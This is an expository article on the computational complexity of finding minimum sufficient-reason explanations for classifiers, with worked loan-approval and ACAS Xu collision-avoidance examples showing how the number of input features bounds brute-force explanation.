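# The number of input features as a parameter in the complexity of explaining classifiers

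## Explanations as feature subsets, and what a complexity parameter is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It may label a loan application "grant" or "refuse", or label a photograph with the name of a bird species. Most classifiers today come from machine learning, so nobody wrote their rules by hand, and a person affected by a decision may reasonably ask what produced it. Researchers in explainable AI have proposed many kinds of answer. One kind is a small set of the input's properties that logically guarantees the decision, whatever the rest of the input contains. The obvious way to find the smallest such set takes time that at least doubles with each additional property of the input, so the number of properties largely determines whether anyone can compute it.

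### Sufficient reasons

A feature is one coordinate of the input as the explanation counts it, for instance a field on a form or a pixel. Write $n$ for the number of features and $D$ for the number of values each can take. As an example, take a journal that screens submissions by program, a setting that comes from Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Suppose the program looks at three yes/no features and follows a two-line rule:

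- Reject a paper that has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
- Reject a paper that cites nothing from this journal. Accept all others.

Here $n = 3$ and $D = 2$. The program rejects a paper with all three faults. We fix its length and font size at their actual values and leave the citations open. A completion is an input that keeps the fixed values and gives the other features any allowed values. There are two completions, one with citations and one without, and the program rejects both. Length and font size together are therefore a sufficient reason, meaning a set of features such that every completion gets the same class. Much of the literature calls this an "abductive explanation".

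The missing citations are also a sufficient reason, and a shorter one. So "smallest" can mean two things. A sufficient reason is minimum if no other has fewer features, and subset-minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. The citation feature alone is minimum. The pair of length and font size is subset-minimal, because dropping either feature allows a completion that is accepted, but it is not minimum, because the citation reason is shorter. The difference in size can be arbitrarily large. If the first line of the rule listed fifty formatting faults instead of two, a paper with all of them and no citations would have a subset-minimal reason of fifty features and a minimum reason of one.

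Subset-minimal reasons are much easier to find. Adding features to a sufficient reason keeps it sufficient, so one can start from the full input, which is always sufficient, and try to drop the features one at a time. A feature that cannot be dropped at one point cannot be dropped later either, so a single pass of $n$ tests is enough. The result depends on the order of the tests. Dropping the citation feature first leaves the pair, while dropping length first leads to the single feature. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) uses this kind of procedure for decision trees.

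A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values one could change, leaving the rest alone, to get a different class.

Researchers have also studied a weaker requirement that covers only a large share of completions, such as 99 percent, rather than all of them. This may be enough for most purposes, but it does not make the problem easier in general, because it requires counting completions. Barceló and colleagues show that exact counting is intractable even for linear models, although good approximations exist for them.

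### The subset search and the completion check

Finding a minimum sufficient reason involves two kinds of work. The subset search runs over the sets of features one might fix, and there are $2^n$ of them. The completion check takes one candidate set and asks whether it really is sufficient, which may mean looking at up to $D^n$ completions. How bad each one is depends on the type of model, and Barceló and colleagues worked this out for three types, with yes/no features and two classes:

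| Model | Completion check | Minimum sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose it accepts when $4a + 3b + c \geq 5$, and the input has $a = b = c = 1$. Changing $a$ to 0 would lower the total by 4, changing $b$ would lower it by 3 and changing $c$ would lower it by 1. The best set of a given size contains the features with the largest possible losses, so we can find it by sorting the features instead of searching through subsets. The set suffices if the model still accepts when all the other features take their worst values. With $a$ fixed, the worst total is 4, which is too low. With $a$ and $b$ fixed it is 7, so two features suffice and one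 does not.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf labelled with a class. The completion check is still easy, because we can remove the branches that contradict the fixed values and see whether all the remaining leaves have the same class. But the search is now hard. The features on the input's path through the tree always form a sufficient reason, though not necessarily a short one. For example, a tree for the journal's rule might test length first, then font size, and reject our paper without testing citations. That path has two features, while the minimum reason contains only citations, which is not on the path.

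NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For a decision tree, if the question is whether some set of at most $k$ features is sufficient, the proof is the set itself. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in the class. Almost nobody expects such an algorithm to exist, though the question remained open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

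A multilayer perceptron is a plain neural network with $L$ layers of $w$ neurons each, where every neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function. The completion check is already hard for these networks. Barceló and colleagues show that they can imitate any logical circuit. For example, a neuron that outputs $\max(0, 1 - x)$ computes NOT, and one that outputs $\max(0, x + y - 1)$ computes AND. Suppose a network computes a logical formula that is false when all its variables are false. The empty set of features is then a sufficient reason for the all-false input exactly when the formula is false under every assignment. Deciding whether this holds is the complement of the satisfiability problem, the standard hard problem of the field. A single completion that changes the output proves that a set of features is not a sufficient reason, but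 proving that it is one requires ruling out every such completion.

The minimum problem for networks combines the difficulty of finding a set with that of checking it. The complexity class $\Sigma_2^p$ covers problems of this kind, which have the form "there is a set such that for all completions the class stays the same". A solver may guess the set, but checking the guess is itself a hard problem. Theorists strongly believe that $\Sigma_2^p$ is larger than NP, which would rule out an efficient translation into a single satisfiability problem. A small change in the model can move the minimum problem from NP to $\Sigma_2^p$. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) treats classifiers that compare an input with stored examples. When features are yes/no and distance is the number of features that differ, the minimum problem is NP-complete if the single closest example determines the class, because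 the completion check is then polynomial. If the three closest examples vote, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

All of this concerns how the computation needed in the worst case grows as models and inputs grow. A particular network may still be easy to explain. For the journal's program, one can write out all eight possible papers by hand.

### Fixed-parameter tractability

Parameterized complexity theory makes this last remark precise. Besides the total input size $N$, we choose a parameter $k$, some number measurable on the instance, and ask whether the faster-than-polynomial growth in running time can be confined to $k$.

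The standard illustration uses two problems about graphs. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that touches every edge. To look for one with at most $k$ nodes, pick any edge that the set does not yet touch. One of its two endpoints must go in, so try both, and continue. After $k$ choices the budget has run out, so there are at most $2^k$ branches, each with a modest amount of work. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to each other. Nobody knows anything for cliques of size $k$ that avoids an exponent growing with $k$, as it does when one simply tries all sets of $k$ nodes, roughly $N^k$ of them. For $N = 1{,}000$ the two running times compare as follows:

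| $k$ | $2^k \times N$ steps | $N^k$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,000 | $10^{15}$ |
| 10 | about 1 million | $10^{30}$ |
| 20 | about 1 billion | $10^{60}$ |

At a billion steps a second, the running times in the middle column rise from 32 microseconds to about one second. In the right-hand column, the first entry takes eleven and a half days and the second takes about thirty trillion years.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (in the class FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot N^c$, where $f$ is any computable function and the exponent $c$ does not depend on $k$. It is in XP if some algorithm solves it in time $N^{f(k)}$, which is polynomial for each fixed $k$, but the exponent may grow with $k$. Vertex cover is in FPT and clique is in XP. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on, called the W-hierarchy, lie between FPT and XP. Clique is the typical problem of W[1], and a problem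 is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for clique. Theorists take W[1]-hardness as strong evidence that a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm. This inference assumes FPT ≠ W[1], the counterpart of P ≠ NP in classical complexity theory.

The obvious parameter to try is the size $k$ of the explanation, since short explanations are easier to read. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, find that for a single decision tree the minimum problem is in XP with this parameter, because one can try all sets of up to $k$ features, but that it is also W[1]-hard. They do get fixed-parameter algorithms from parameters that describe the model's structure. For a group of trees that vote, for instance, it is enough that the number of trees is small and that in each tree one of the two classes has few leaves. For neural networks, the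 problem is hard even when the explanation has size zero, as the argument about the empty set above showed.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted

Many papers in this area rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was found to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It states that for some constant $c > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $v$ variables in time $2^{cv}$ times a polynomial, where 3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have at most three variables each. ETH was attractive because it gave specific lower bounds on running time, whereas W[1]-hardness is only evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could find a clique of size $k$ in time $f(k) \cdot N^{o(k)}$, so trying all sets of size $k$ was essentially the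 best possible method.

OpenAI released a refutation on October 26, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic independently published another later that month. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new running time as $2^{O(v \log\log v / \sqrt{\log v})}$ times a polynomial. By the end of November there was also a simpler refutation, reported in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). The practical gain is slight. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for a million variables would fall from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm is no advance for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is probably true of the completion check for a neural network, since the translation has to encode the network's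 arithmetic.

The W[1]-hardness results for explanations still hold, because they rely only on FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implied this weaker assumption, but nobody has shown the converse, so the failure of ETH does not refute it. Exact running-time bounds do need a different assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers many of them from FPT ≠ W[1] alone. The clique bound now depends on a separate conjecture about cliques in a square grid of nodes. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not affect, and show that many of the old bounds hold under it with slightly smaller exponents.

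### Which parameters help

An algorithm with running time $2^k \times N$ is impractical when $k$ is 100. A parameter is therefore useful only if it stays small in the instances people care about, and theory alone cannot show whether it does. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) make the same point in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* and call for theorists and experimenters to work on it together. Their candidate parameters for neural networks include the number of layers, the width of the layers, the largest weight and the number of input units, which for a plain network is the number of features $n$.

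Most of the parameters on that list don't make sufficient reasons easier to compute. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem stays W[1]-hard when the parameter combines the depth of the network, the number of outputs, the largest weight, the largest bias and the size of the explanation. This holds even with one hidden layer. So the problem can still be intractable when the network is shallow, its weights are small and the explanation is short.

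That combination does not include the number of input units, and it could not have. With $n$ features of $D$ values each, there are at most $2^n$ sets to search and $D^n$ completions to check, however large the network is. Trying everything therefore takes some function of $n$ and $D$ times the time needed to run the network, which is what fixed-parameter tractability requires. The same paper also studies the problem of finding a small group of neurons that reproduces a network's behaviour by itself, which stays W[1]-hard even when the parameter includes the number of inputs. The search in that problem is over neurons, and a network with few inputs can have very many neurons.

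In practice, the size of $n$ depends partly on what counts as a feature. A loan form may have a handful of fields. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of features if each pixel counts as one, or perhaps a few hundred if the features are named attributes such as the colour of a wing.

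## A loan classifier with four features: how brute force works

Suppose a bank decides on small loans from four yes/no features: steady income (I), no past default (D), a guarantor (G) and home ownership (O). In this example D is the name of a feature, and every feature has two values. The program approves an application if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The applicant has no past default, and also has a steady income or a guarantor.
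- The applicant has a steady income, a guarantor and a home.

An applicant with all four properties gets the loan and asks why. Both {D, I} and {D, G} are sufficient reasons, because each guarantees approval through the first condition. The set {I, G, O} is also sufficient, through the second condition. All three are subset-minimal. No single feature is enough, because the program rejects anyone with only one of the four properties, so {D, I} and {D, G} are the minimum reasons.

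We could find the answer here by reading the rule. A neural network has no rule to read, so a procedure that only runs the program and looks at its decisions is useful.

### Trying every set separately

The naive procedure goes through all 16 sets of features. For each one it runs the program on every completion. The empty set has 16 completions, each of the four single features has 8, each of the six pairs has 4, each of the four triples has 2, and the full set has 1. The total is

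$$16 + 4 \times 8 + 6 \times 4 + 4 \times 2 + 1 = 81.$$

In each check, a feature is in one of three states: fixed, free with its actual value, or free with the opposite value. Brute force therefore makes $3^4 = 81$ checks for four features and $3^n$ for $n$ features.

Most of this work is repetition. There are only 16 different inputs, so the program checks each about five times on average. It checks the applicant's own input 16 times, because that input is a completion of every set.

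### Running the program once per input

A better procedure runs the program once on each of the $2^n$ inputs. It describes each input by its flip set, the set of features on which it differs from the applicant, and marks the flip set if the program's decision changes. For our applicant the result is:

| Features flipped | Still approved | Refused, so marked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the applicant | |
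| 1 | I; D; G; O | |
| 2 | IO; GO | ID; IG; DG; DO |
| 3 | | IDG; IDO; IGO; DGO |
| 4 | | IDGO |

A set $A$ of features is a sufficient reason if and only if no marked flip set lies wholly outside $A$. Every completion of $A$ agrees with the applicant on $A$, so its flip set lies wholly outside $A$. Conversely, flipping any set of features outside $A$ leaves the values on $A$ unchanged and so gives a completion of $A$. The completions of $A$ therefore correspond exactly to the flip sets outside $A$, and they all get the applicant's class exactly when none of those flip sets is marked.

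The procedure passes the marks up from each set to its supersets, because searching for marked sets outside each $A$ separately would take $3^n$ steps again. For each feature $i$ in turn, it goes through all sets that contain $i$ and marks a set if the same set without $i$ is marked. This takes $n$ rounds over a list of $2^n$ sets, or about $n \times 2^n$ simple steps.

After the last round, a set has a mark exactly when it contains an originally marked set. We prove this by induction on the rounds. After round $i$, a set $S$ has a mark exactly when removing some of the features $1, \dots, i$ from $S$, possibly none, gives an originally marked set. This holds before the first round, when no features can be removed yet. In round $i+1$, $S$ also gets a mark if $S$ without feature $i+1$ has one, so that feature can now be removed too. The order within a round does not matter, because the marks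 of sets without feature $i+1$ do not change during the round.

$A$ is sufficient exactly when the set of all features outside $A$ has no mark. Removing a largest unmarked set from the four features therefore leaves a minimum reason. The largest unmarked sets in the table are IO and GO, which leave {D, G} and {D, I}. The third reason, {I, G, O}, is left by removing the unmarked set D. It is subset-minimal because adding any other feature to D gives a marked set.

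For this applicant, passing the marks up changes nothing, because gaining one of the four properties never turns an approval into a refusal. It does matter for someone who owns a home but has none of the other three properties, whom the program refuses. Flipping I, G and O together gives an applicant with an income and a guarantor but no home and a past default. The program refuses this applicant too, so the set IGO has no mark at first. Flipping only I and G, which keeps the home, leads to an approval. The mark on IG passes up to IGO, so {D} is not sufficient. Without this step, the past default alone would wrongly count as a sufficient reason for the refusal. The minimum reasons are the pairs {I, D}, {I, G} and {D, G}.

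The 16 decisions are the same for every applicant, so a bank can store them once and repeat only the marking for each new applicant. The shortcut from the previous section, which drops features one at a time, has little advantage here. If it tries to drop O, G, I and D in that order, it may run the program on $2 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 22$ completions, more than the 16 different inputs, and it guarantees only a subset-minimal reason.

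### How far this goes

If one run of the program takes time $t$, the whole procedure takes about $2^n \times t + n \times 2^n$ steps. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in $n$ for any model that runs in polynomial time on yes/no features, including large groups of decision trees that vote.

The next table compares how long the two procedures take at a billion steps a second, counting a run of the program as one step. The last column gives the memory needed to store one mark per set.

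| $n$ | Naive, $3^n$ | Marking, $n \times 2^n$ | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 microseconds | 10 microseconds | 128 bytes |
| 20 | 3.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 131 kilobytes |
| 30 | 2.4 days | 32 seconds | 134 megabytes |
| 40 | 385 years | 12 hours | 137 gigabytes |
| 60 | 1.3 trillion years | 2,200 years | 144 petabytes |

Real models are slower than this. If a small network needs a microsecond per input, running it on all inputs takes 18 minutes for 30 features and almost 13 days for 40. The runs are independent, so a thousand machines could cut the time for 40 features to 18 minutes, but ten more features would bring it back to almost 13 days. The method stops being practical somewhere between 30 and 45 features, and better hardware raises this limit only slowly.

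### Whether the base can be smaller than 2

With a running time of $1.5^n$, 60 features would take 37 billion steps, or only 37 seconds at the speed in the table. For linear models even this is needlessly slow, because sorting the features is enough. For neural networks the obstacle is Circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical circuit can ever output "true". Checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason includes this problem. When Barceló and colleagues turn a circuit into a network, they add neurons but no input features. So an algorithm that explained networks in time $1.5^n$ times a polynomial would solve Circuit-SAT equally fast for circuits with $n$ inputs.

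Until October 2026 there was a standard argument that no such algorithm exists. It used the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a clause length $r$ such that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas with at most $r$ variables per clause in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$, where $n$ is the total number of variables. So as clauses get longer, the best possible base approaches 2. Every such formula is also a circuit with $n$ inputs, so an algorithm with base 1.5 for networks would decide satisfiability with base 1.5 for every clause length, which contradicts SETH.

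SETH implies the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so refuting the latter also refuted SETH. Computational Complexity reports that the new algorithm solves satisfiability in subexponential time for every fixed clause length and also counts the satisfying assignments. The argument for base 2 therefore no longer works as it stands.

The new algorithm still doesn't explain networks any faster, because the usual translation of a circuit into short clauses adds one variable for each gate. A network with 40 features, 100 hidden neurons and 8-bit weights needs something like 100,000 gates for its additions alone. Brute force has an exponent of 40, while the new bound has an exponent of about 99,500, even if its hidden constant is 1. The translation gives a better exponent only for circuits with hardly more gates than inputs, and then only for very large $n$.

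In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated the input size at which OpenAI's algorithm begins to do anything other than exhaustive search. For the version with the best bound, the formula must have at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula, so in practice the algorithm is brute force.

The theoretical case that base 2 is optimal now needs a hypothesis about circuits instead of formulas with short clauses, namely that no algorithm solves Circuit-SAT in time $c^n$ times a polynomial for any $c < 2$. SETH implied this hypothesis, but the refutation of SETH does not refute it, because circuits may have many more gates than inputs. *Circuits and Backdoors* (Lampis, 2024) had already examined several weaker versions of SETH, some of them from circuit complexity. The circuit hypothesis is plausible, since nobody knows a general method that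 gets below $2^n$ for large circuits. But a year ago most specialists would have said much the same about formulas with short clauses, so the claim that base 2 is "probably optimal" deserves less confidence than it used to.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt, which Brunner and colleagues consider still plausible, gives a cruder bound. The hypothesis is that the exponent in the running time of any satisfiability algorithm must grow almost in proportion to the length of the formula. If so, no algorithm can explain networks in time $2^{n^{0.9}}$ times a polynomial, but a base smaller than 2, such as 1.5, remains possible.

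Brute force multiplies $2^n$ by the size of the circuit. In *Self-Improvement for Circuit-Analysis Problems*, Williams (2024) considered algorithms whose running time adds an exponential term to a circuit-size term instead. He proved that if Circuit-SAT for $n$ inputs and $N$ gates can be solved in time $1{,}000{,}000^n + N^{1+\varepsilon}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$, then it can also be solved in time $(1+\varepsilon)^n + N^{1+\varepsilon}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$, which brings the base as close to 1 as we like. Williams pointed out that this would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which used to be a good reason to think it impossible. That reason no longer holds, although a base close to 1 for arbitrary circuits would go far beyond the algorithms of October.

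Nobody can settle this question without assuming some hypothesis. If P equals NP, even Circuit-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm. A natural way to prove a lower bound on running time is to show that a problem needs large circuits, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that not even a superlinear lower bound on circuit size is known for problems in NP.

### The number of features and the size of the explanation

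Fixed-parameter tractability in $n$ is a weaker result than fixed-parameter tractability in the size $k$ of the explanation. A minimum reason never has more than $n$ features, so an algorithm that is fast whenever $k$ is small is also fast whenever $n$ is small. The converse fails because $n$ can be large when $k$ is small. A bank may collect 200 features about each applicant and still decide most cases on three of them. Then $k$ is 3, but an algorithm that takes $2^{200}$ steps is infeasible. Decision trees are one case where the two results differ, since finding a minimum reason for them is fixed-parameter tractable in $n$ by the marking procedure but W[1]-hard in $k$.

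A small $k$ is still useful for decision trees. With 60 features there are 36,051 sets of at most three features, and for a tree we can check whether each one is sufficient in a moment, whereas the marking procedure would take 2,200 years. For a neural network, short candidates are the hardest to check, because fixing 3 of 60 features leaves $2^{57}$ completions.

Contrastive explanations, the sets of features one could change to get a different class, are easier in this respect. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) proves that finding a smallest one is in XP with parameter $k$ for every model that runs in polynomial time. Every feature in a smallest contrastive set must change, since otherwise a smaller set would do. With yes/no features, checking a candidate set therefore takes only one run of the model, with all the set's features flipped. For the applicant with all four properties,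 four runs rule out the single features, and a fifth shows that losing both I and D leads to a refusal.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* uses as parameters the number of models that vote, the size of the largest one, the number of leaves of the rarer class in a tree, the number and length of the rules in a rule-based model, and the size of the explanation. The number of features, $n$, is not among them. A likely reason is that brute force would make every case in the paper tractable with $n$ as the parameter, so the results would not distinguish one type of model from another.

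Some of the listed parameters limit $n$ indirectly. Ten trees with at most five internal nodes each can test at most 50 different features. No other feature affects the decision, so we can leave the rest out before we start. The number of leaves of the rarer class, by contrast, can be small even when $n$ is large. For example, a tree might test 200 conditions in turn and approve an application only if all of them hold. It has 200 features and one approving leaf. The paper's algorithm handles such trees by translating them into circuits whose structural complexity depends on the number of leaves of the rarer class and not on $n$. This tree's decisions are simple to explain, since a refusal needs only one failed condition as its reason and an approval needs all 200.

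### When only past decisions count

So far a sufficient reason has had to hold for every possible applicant. A weaker requirement is that it fit the decisions already on record. *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, 2023) studies this version, which treats the model as a black box and considers only the rows of a data table. An anchor is a set of features such that every row that agrees with the applicant on all of them has the same class as the applicant. Its coverage is the number of other rows that agree with the applicant on those features.

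Suppose the bank has these six decisions on file, all made by the program above:

| Past applicant | I | D | G | O | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes | refused |
| 2 | no | yes | no | yes | refused |
| 3 | no | no | no | no | refused |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | approved |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no | approved |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | yes | approved |

For the applicant with all four properties, {G} is now an anchor, because nobody on file had a guarantor and was refused. Its coverage is 2. But {G} is not a sufficient reason, because the program would refuse an applicant who had a guarantor and none of the other properties. Once such an applicant was on file, {G} would stop being an anchor. Every sufficient reason is an anchor for any table that the model has labelled, but the converse holds only if the table includes enough of the possible inputs. A minimum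 anchor can therefore be shorter than a minimum sufficient reason and fail to predict the model's decision on a new input.

With the table, checking a candidate is easy, because one reads through the rows instead of trying all completions. Finding a small anchor is still hard. Each refused row differs from the applicant on a set of features, which is {D, G} for the first row, {I, G} for the second and all four features for the third. An anchor must contain at least one feature from each set. This is the hitting set problem, which is W[2]-hard in the size $k$ of the solution. Trying all sets of up to $k$ features takes about $n^k$ times the number of rows, so the problem is in XP.

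Ordyniak and colleagues get a fixed-parameter algorithm by adding a second parameter $\delta$, the largest number of features on which the applicant differs from any row of a different class. The algorithm works like the one for vertex cover in the previous section, with features as nodes and refused rows as edges, except that each row offers up to $\delta$ choices instead of two, so there are at most $\delta^k$ branches. Bounding $\delta$ alone is not enough, because vertex cover is the case $\delta = 2$ and is NP-hard when $k$ may be large. They report that in real data the largest difference between two rows tends to be surprisingly small, so using both parameters may be useful in practice.

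The number of values per feature makes no difference in this version, because only whether a row agrees with the applicant on a feature matters. One can therefore replace every value with "same" or "different" before starting. As a result, a feature with many values can be an anchor that explains nothing. For example, if no one else on file has exactly the applicant's income, then income alone meets the definition of an anchor, with a coverage of zero. Requiring a minimum coverage rules out such anchors and doesn't change the complexity in any of the cases the paper studies.

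### How the encoding changes the count

The bank in our example has four yes/no features because we designed it that way. Real loan data must first be converted to yes/no features, which can change $n$ a great deal. A common test case is the German credit data set, which Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg contributed to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. It describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 attributes. Seven are numbers, such as age and loan amount. The other 13 are categories, including some similar to our four features: time in the current job, credit history, guarantors and housing.

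Many learning algorithms accept only numbers, so practitioners usually use one-hot encoding, which replaces each categorical attribute with yes/no columns, one for each possible value. Housing, for example, has the values "own", "rent" and "for free", so it becomes three columns. The purpose of the loan becomes ten. The 13 categorical attributes become 54 columns, and the seven numerical attributes bring the data set to 61.

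Let us keep the seven numbers at the applicant's actual values and look only at the categories. One could also write each category as a binary number, which takes 29 columns. The three encodings compare as follows:

| Encoding | $n$ | Sets of features | Input patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attributes | 13 | 8,192 | 34.6 million |
| Binary numbers | 29 | 537 million | 537 million |
| One-hot | 54 | $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ |

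The information about the applicant is the same in all three. Brute force is easy with the original attributes, because 34.6 million inputs take 35 seconds at a microsecond per run. The marking procedure also works for features with more than two values, if each input marks the set of features where it differs from the applicant. With one-hot columns, storing the marks alone would take over two petabytes.

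One-hot encoding also affects which explanations are correct. Only about one in 500 million of its patterns describes a possible applicant. The rest include patterns in which someone both owns and rents their home, or has no housing status. Suppose a model approves an applicant if the "own" column minus the "rent" column is at least 1. For a home owner, the "own" column should be a sufficient reason. But if completions include every pattern, one of them has "yes" in both columns and the model refuses it, so the reason must also mention that the applicant does not rent. Running the model only on possible applicants fixes this. The proof of the marking procedure still works if "completion" means "possible completion" throughout.

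The extra columns have an advantage, since they allow a reason such as "does not rent", which covers both owners and people who live somewhere for free. An explanation in terms of the original attribute has to fix the housing status completely, so it covers fewer people. The binary encoding lacks this advantage, though it keeps $n$ small enough for brute force. A reason might then be that the second digit of the code for the loan's purpose is 1, which would mean nothing to the applicant.

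One-hot encoding causes fewer problems for the table of past decisions. Two different values of an attribute differ in exactly two columns, so the parameter $\delta$ at most doubles, and for the 13 categorical attributes it cannot exceed 26. None of these encodings helps with the seven numerical attributes in the original problem, where a reason must hold for every possible applicant. Age and loan amount have too many values to try them all, so a method for such features has to handle whole ranges of values at once.

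## An aircraft collision-avoidance network with five continuous inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, describe how neural networks came into it. The designers first computed a table that scores every advisory in every situation. It took up two gigabytes, too much for practical flight hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it, which need only 2.4 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and takes five numbers as input:

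- the distance to the intruder
- the angle at which the intruder lies, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also measured from the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

Two further quantities determine which of the 45 networks runs: the previous advisory, which takes one of five values, and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude, which takes one of nine.

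These networks became a standard test for neural network verification, in which researchers try to prove statements about all of a network's inputs in a given range. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes them, with ten properties to prove. One property is that the system commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this is close to a completion check, since it involves restricting some inputs and determining whether the advisory is acceptable for every value of the rest.

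Five features have only 32 subsets, so the subset search is trivial. The completion check is difficult because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, which gives every subset that leaves a feature free infinitely many completions.

### Rounding the inputs to a grid

Jia and Rinard made the number of completions finite by rounding each input to the nearest value on a list before the network runs. Their lists contain 32 distances up to 56,000 feet, 41 values for each of the two angles and four for each speed. The network can then receive only

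$$32 \times 41 \times 41 \times 4 \times 4 = 860{,}672$$

different inputs, and one can run it on all of them.

The original training data were not available for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard trained two networks of their own on a table from a modified version of HorizontalCAS, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes as an open-source proof of concept inspired by early prototypes. For comparison, they ran ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal computation, on one of the ten properties. This property states that the network should advise a strong left turn when a nearby intruder is in a certain position, even if the previous advisory was weak right.

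| | Small network (5 hidden layers of 50) | Large network (7 hidden layers of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All 860,672 grid inputs, one processor core | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| One property with ReluVal, several cores | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |

The large network made ReluVal about 275 times slower but enumeration only about twice as slow, because enumeration just runs the network. The comparison favors enumeration in that ReluVal solves the harder problem, without rounding. But it is also unfair to enumeration, because only 60 of the grid inputs fall within the property's ranges, and checking those took 0.002 seconds.

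### Every sufficient reason from one table

The list of 860,672 advisories also determines every sufficient reason for every input of the rounded network. The marking procedure from the loan example would find these reasons for one encounter at a time, but this table is small enough to process all encounters at once.

We give each feature one extra value, "free", so that a partial description of an encounter fixes some features and marks the others as free. There are $33 \times 42 \times 42 \times 5 \times 5 = 1{,}455{,}300$ such descriptions, including the complete ones. For each description, a table stores the advisory that all its completions get, or "mixed" if they don't all get the same one. We fill in the table one feature at a time. For each combination of the other features' values, we compare the entries for all the original values of the current feature. If they all contain the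 same advisory, we copy it to the entry where the current feature is free, and otherwise we write "mixed" there. This takes fewer than five million reads, or a few thousandths of a second.

Explaining an advisory takes 32 lookups, one for each set of the encounter's five features that can be fixed at their actual values. A set is a sufficient reason if its entry is not "mixed", and the smallest such sets are the minimum sufficient reasons. Suppose the intruder is 56,000 feet away and the advisory is "clear of conflict". If the entry that fixes only the distance is also "clear of conflict", distance alone is a sufficient reason, because the network gives the same advisory for all 26,896 combinations of angles and speeds at that distance.

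The method can also include the two quantities that select the network. Jia and Rinard's grid has seven values for the time and five for the previous advisory, which would give 35 networks and about 30 million inputs. Evaluating them all at the speed of the large network would take 30 seconds. An explanation could then include the previous advisory, or show that it made no difference.

Computing time rises quickly with more features. The next table shows the effect of adding inputs with 41 values each, assuming that the large network takes no longer to run than before.

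| Extra inputs | Grid inputs | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 860,672 | 0.9 seconds |
| 1 | 35 million | 36 seconds |
| 2 | 1.4 billion | 24 minutes |
| 3 | 59 billion | 17 hours |
| 5 | $1.0 \times 10^{14}$ | 3.2 years |
| 10 | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 370 million years |

With ten extra inputs there are still only 32,768 sets of features, so the difficulty comes from the number of completions. Each new feature doubles the number of sets but multiplies the number of completions by 41, whereas the two grew at the same rate for the bank's yes/no features. A second intruder would add four inputs (its distance, angle, heading and speed), which on the same grid would raise the time from under a second to about two days. A third intruder would raise it to more than a thousand years.

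Enumeration is a fixed-parameter algorithm only if $D$ is a parameter along with $n$. If $D$ can grow, enumeration is an XP algorithm. This difference will matter for text, where $D$ is the vocabulary size.

### What rounding changes

Jia and Rinard propose keeping the rounding step in the aircraft, so that the aircraft runs the same network that was explained. The reasons in the table are then exactly right, including any effects of floating-point arithmetic. If engineers rounded inputs only for the analysis and ran the original network in flight, the reasons could be wrong, because the advisory may change between two grid values.

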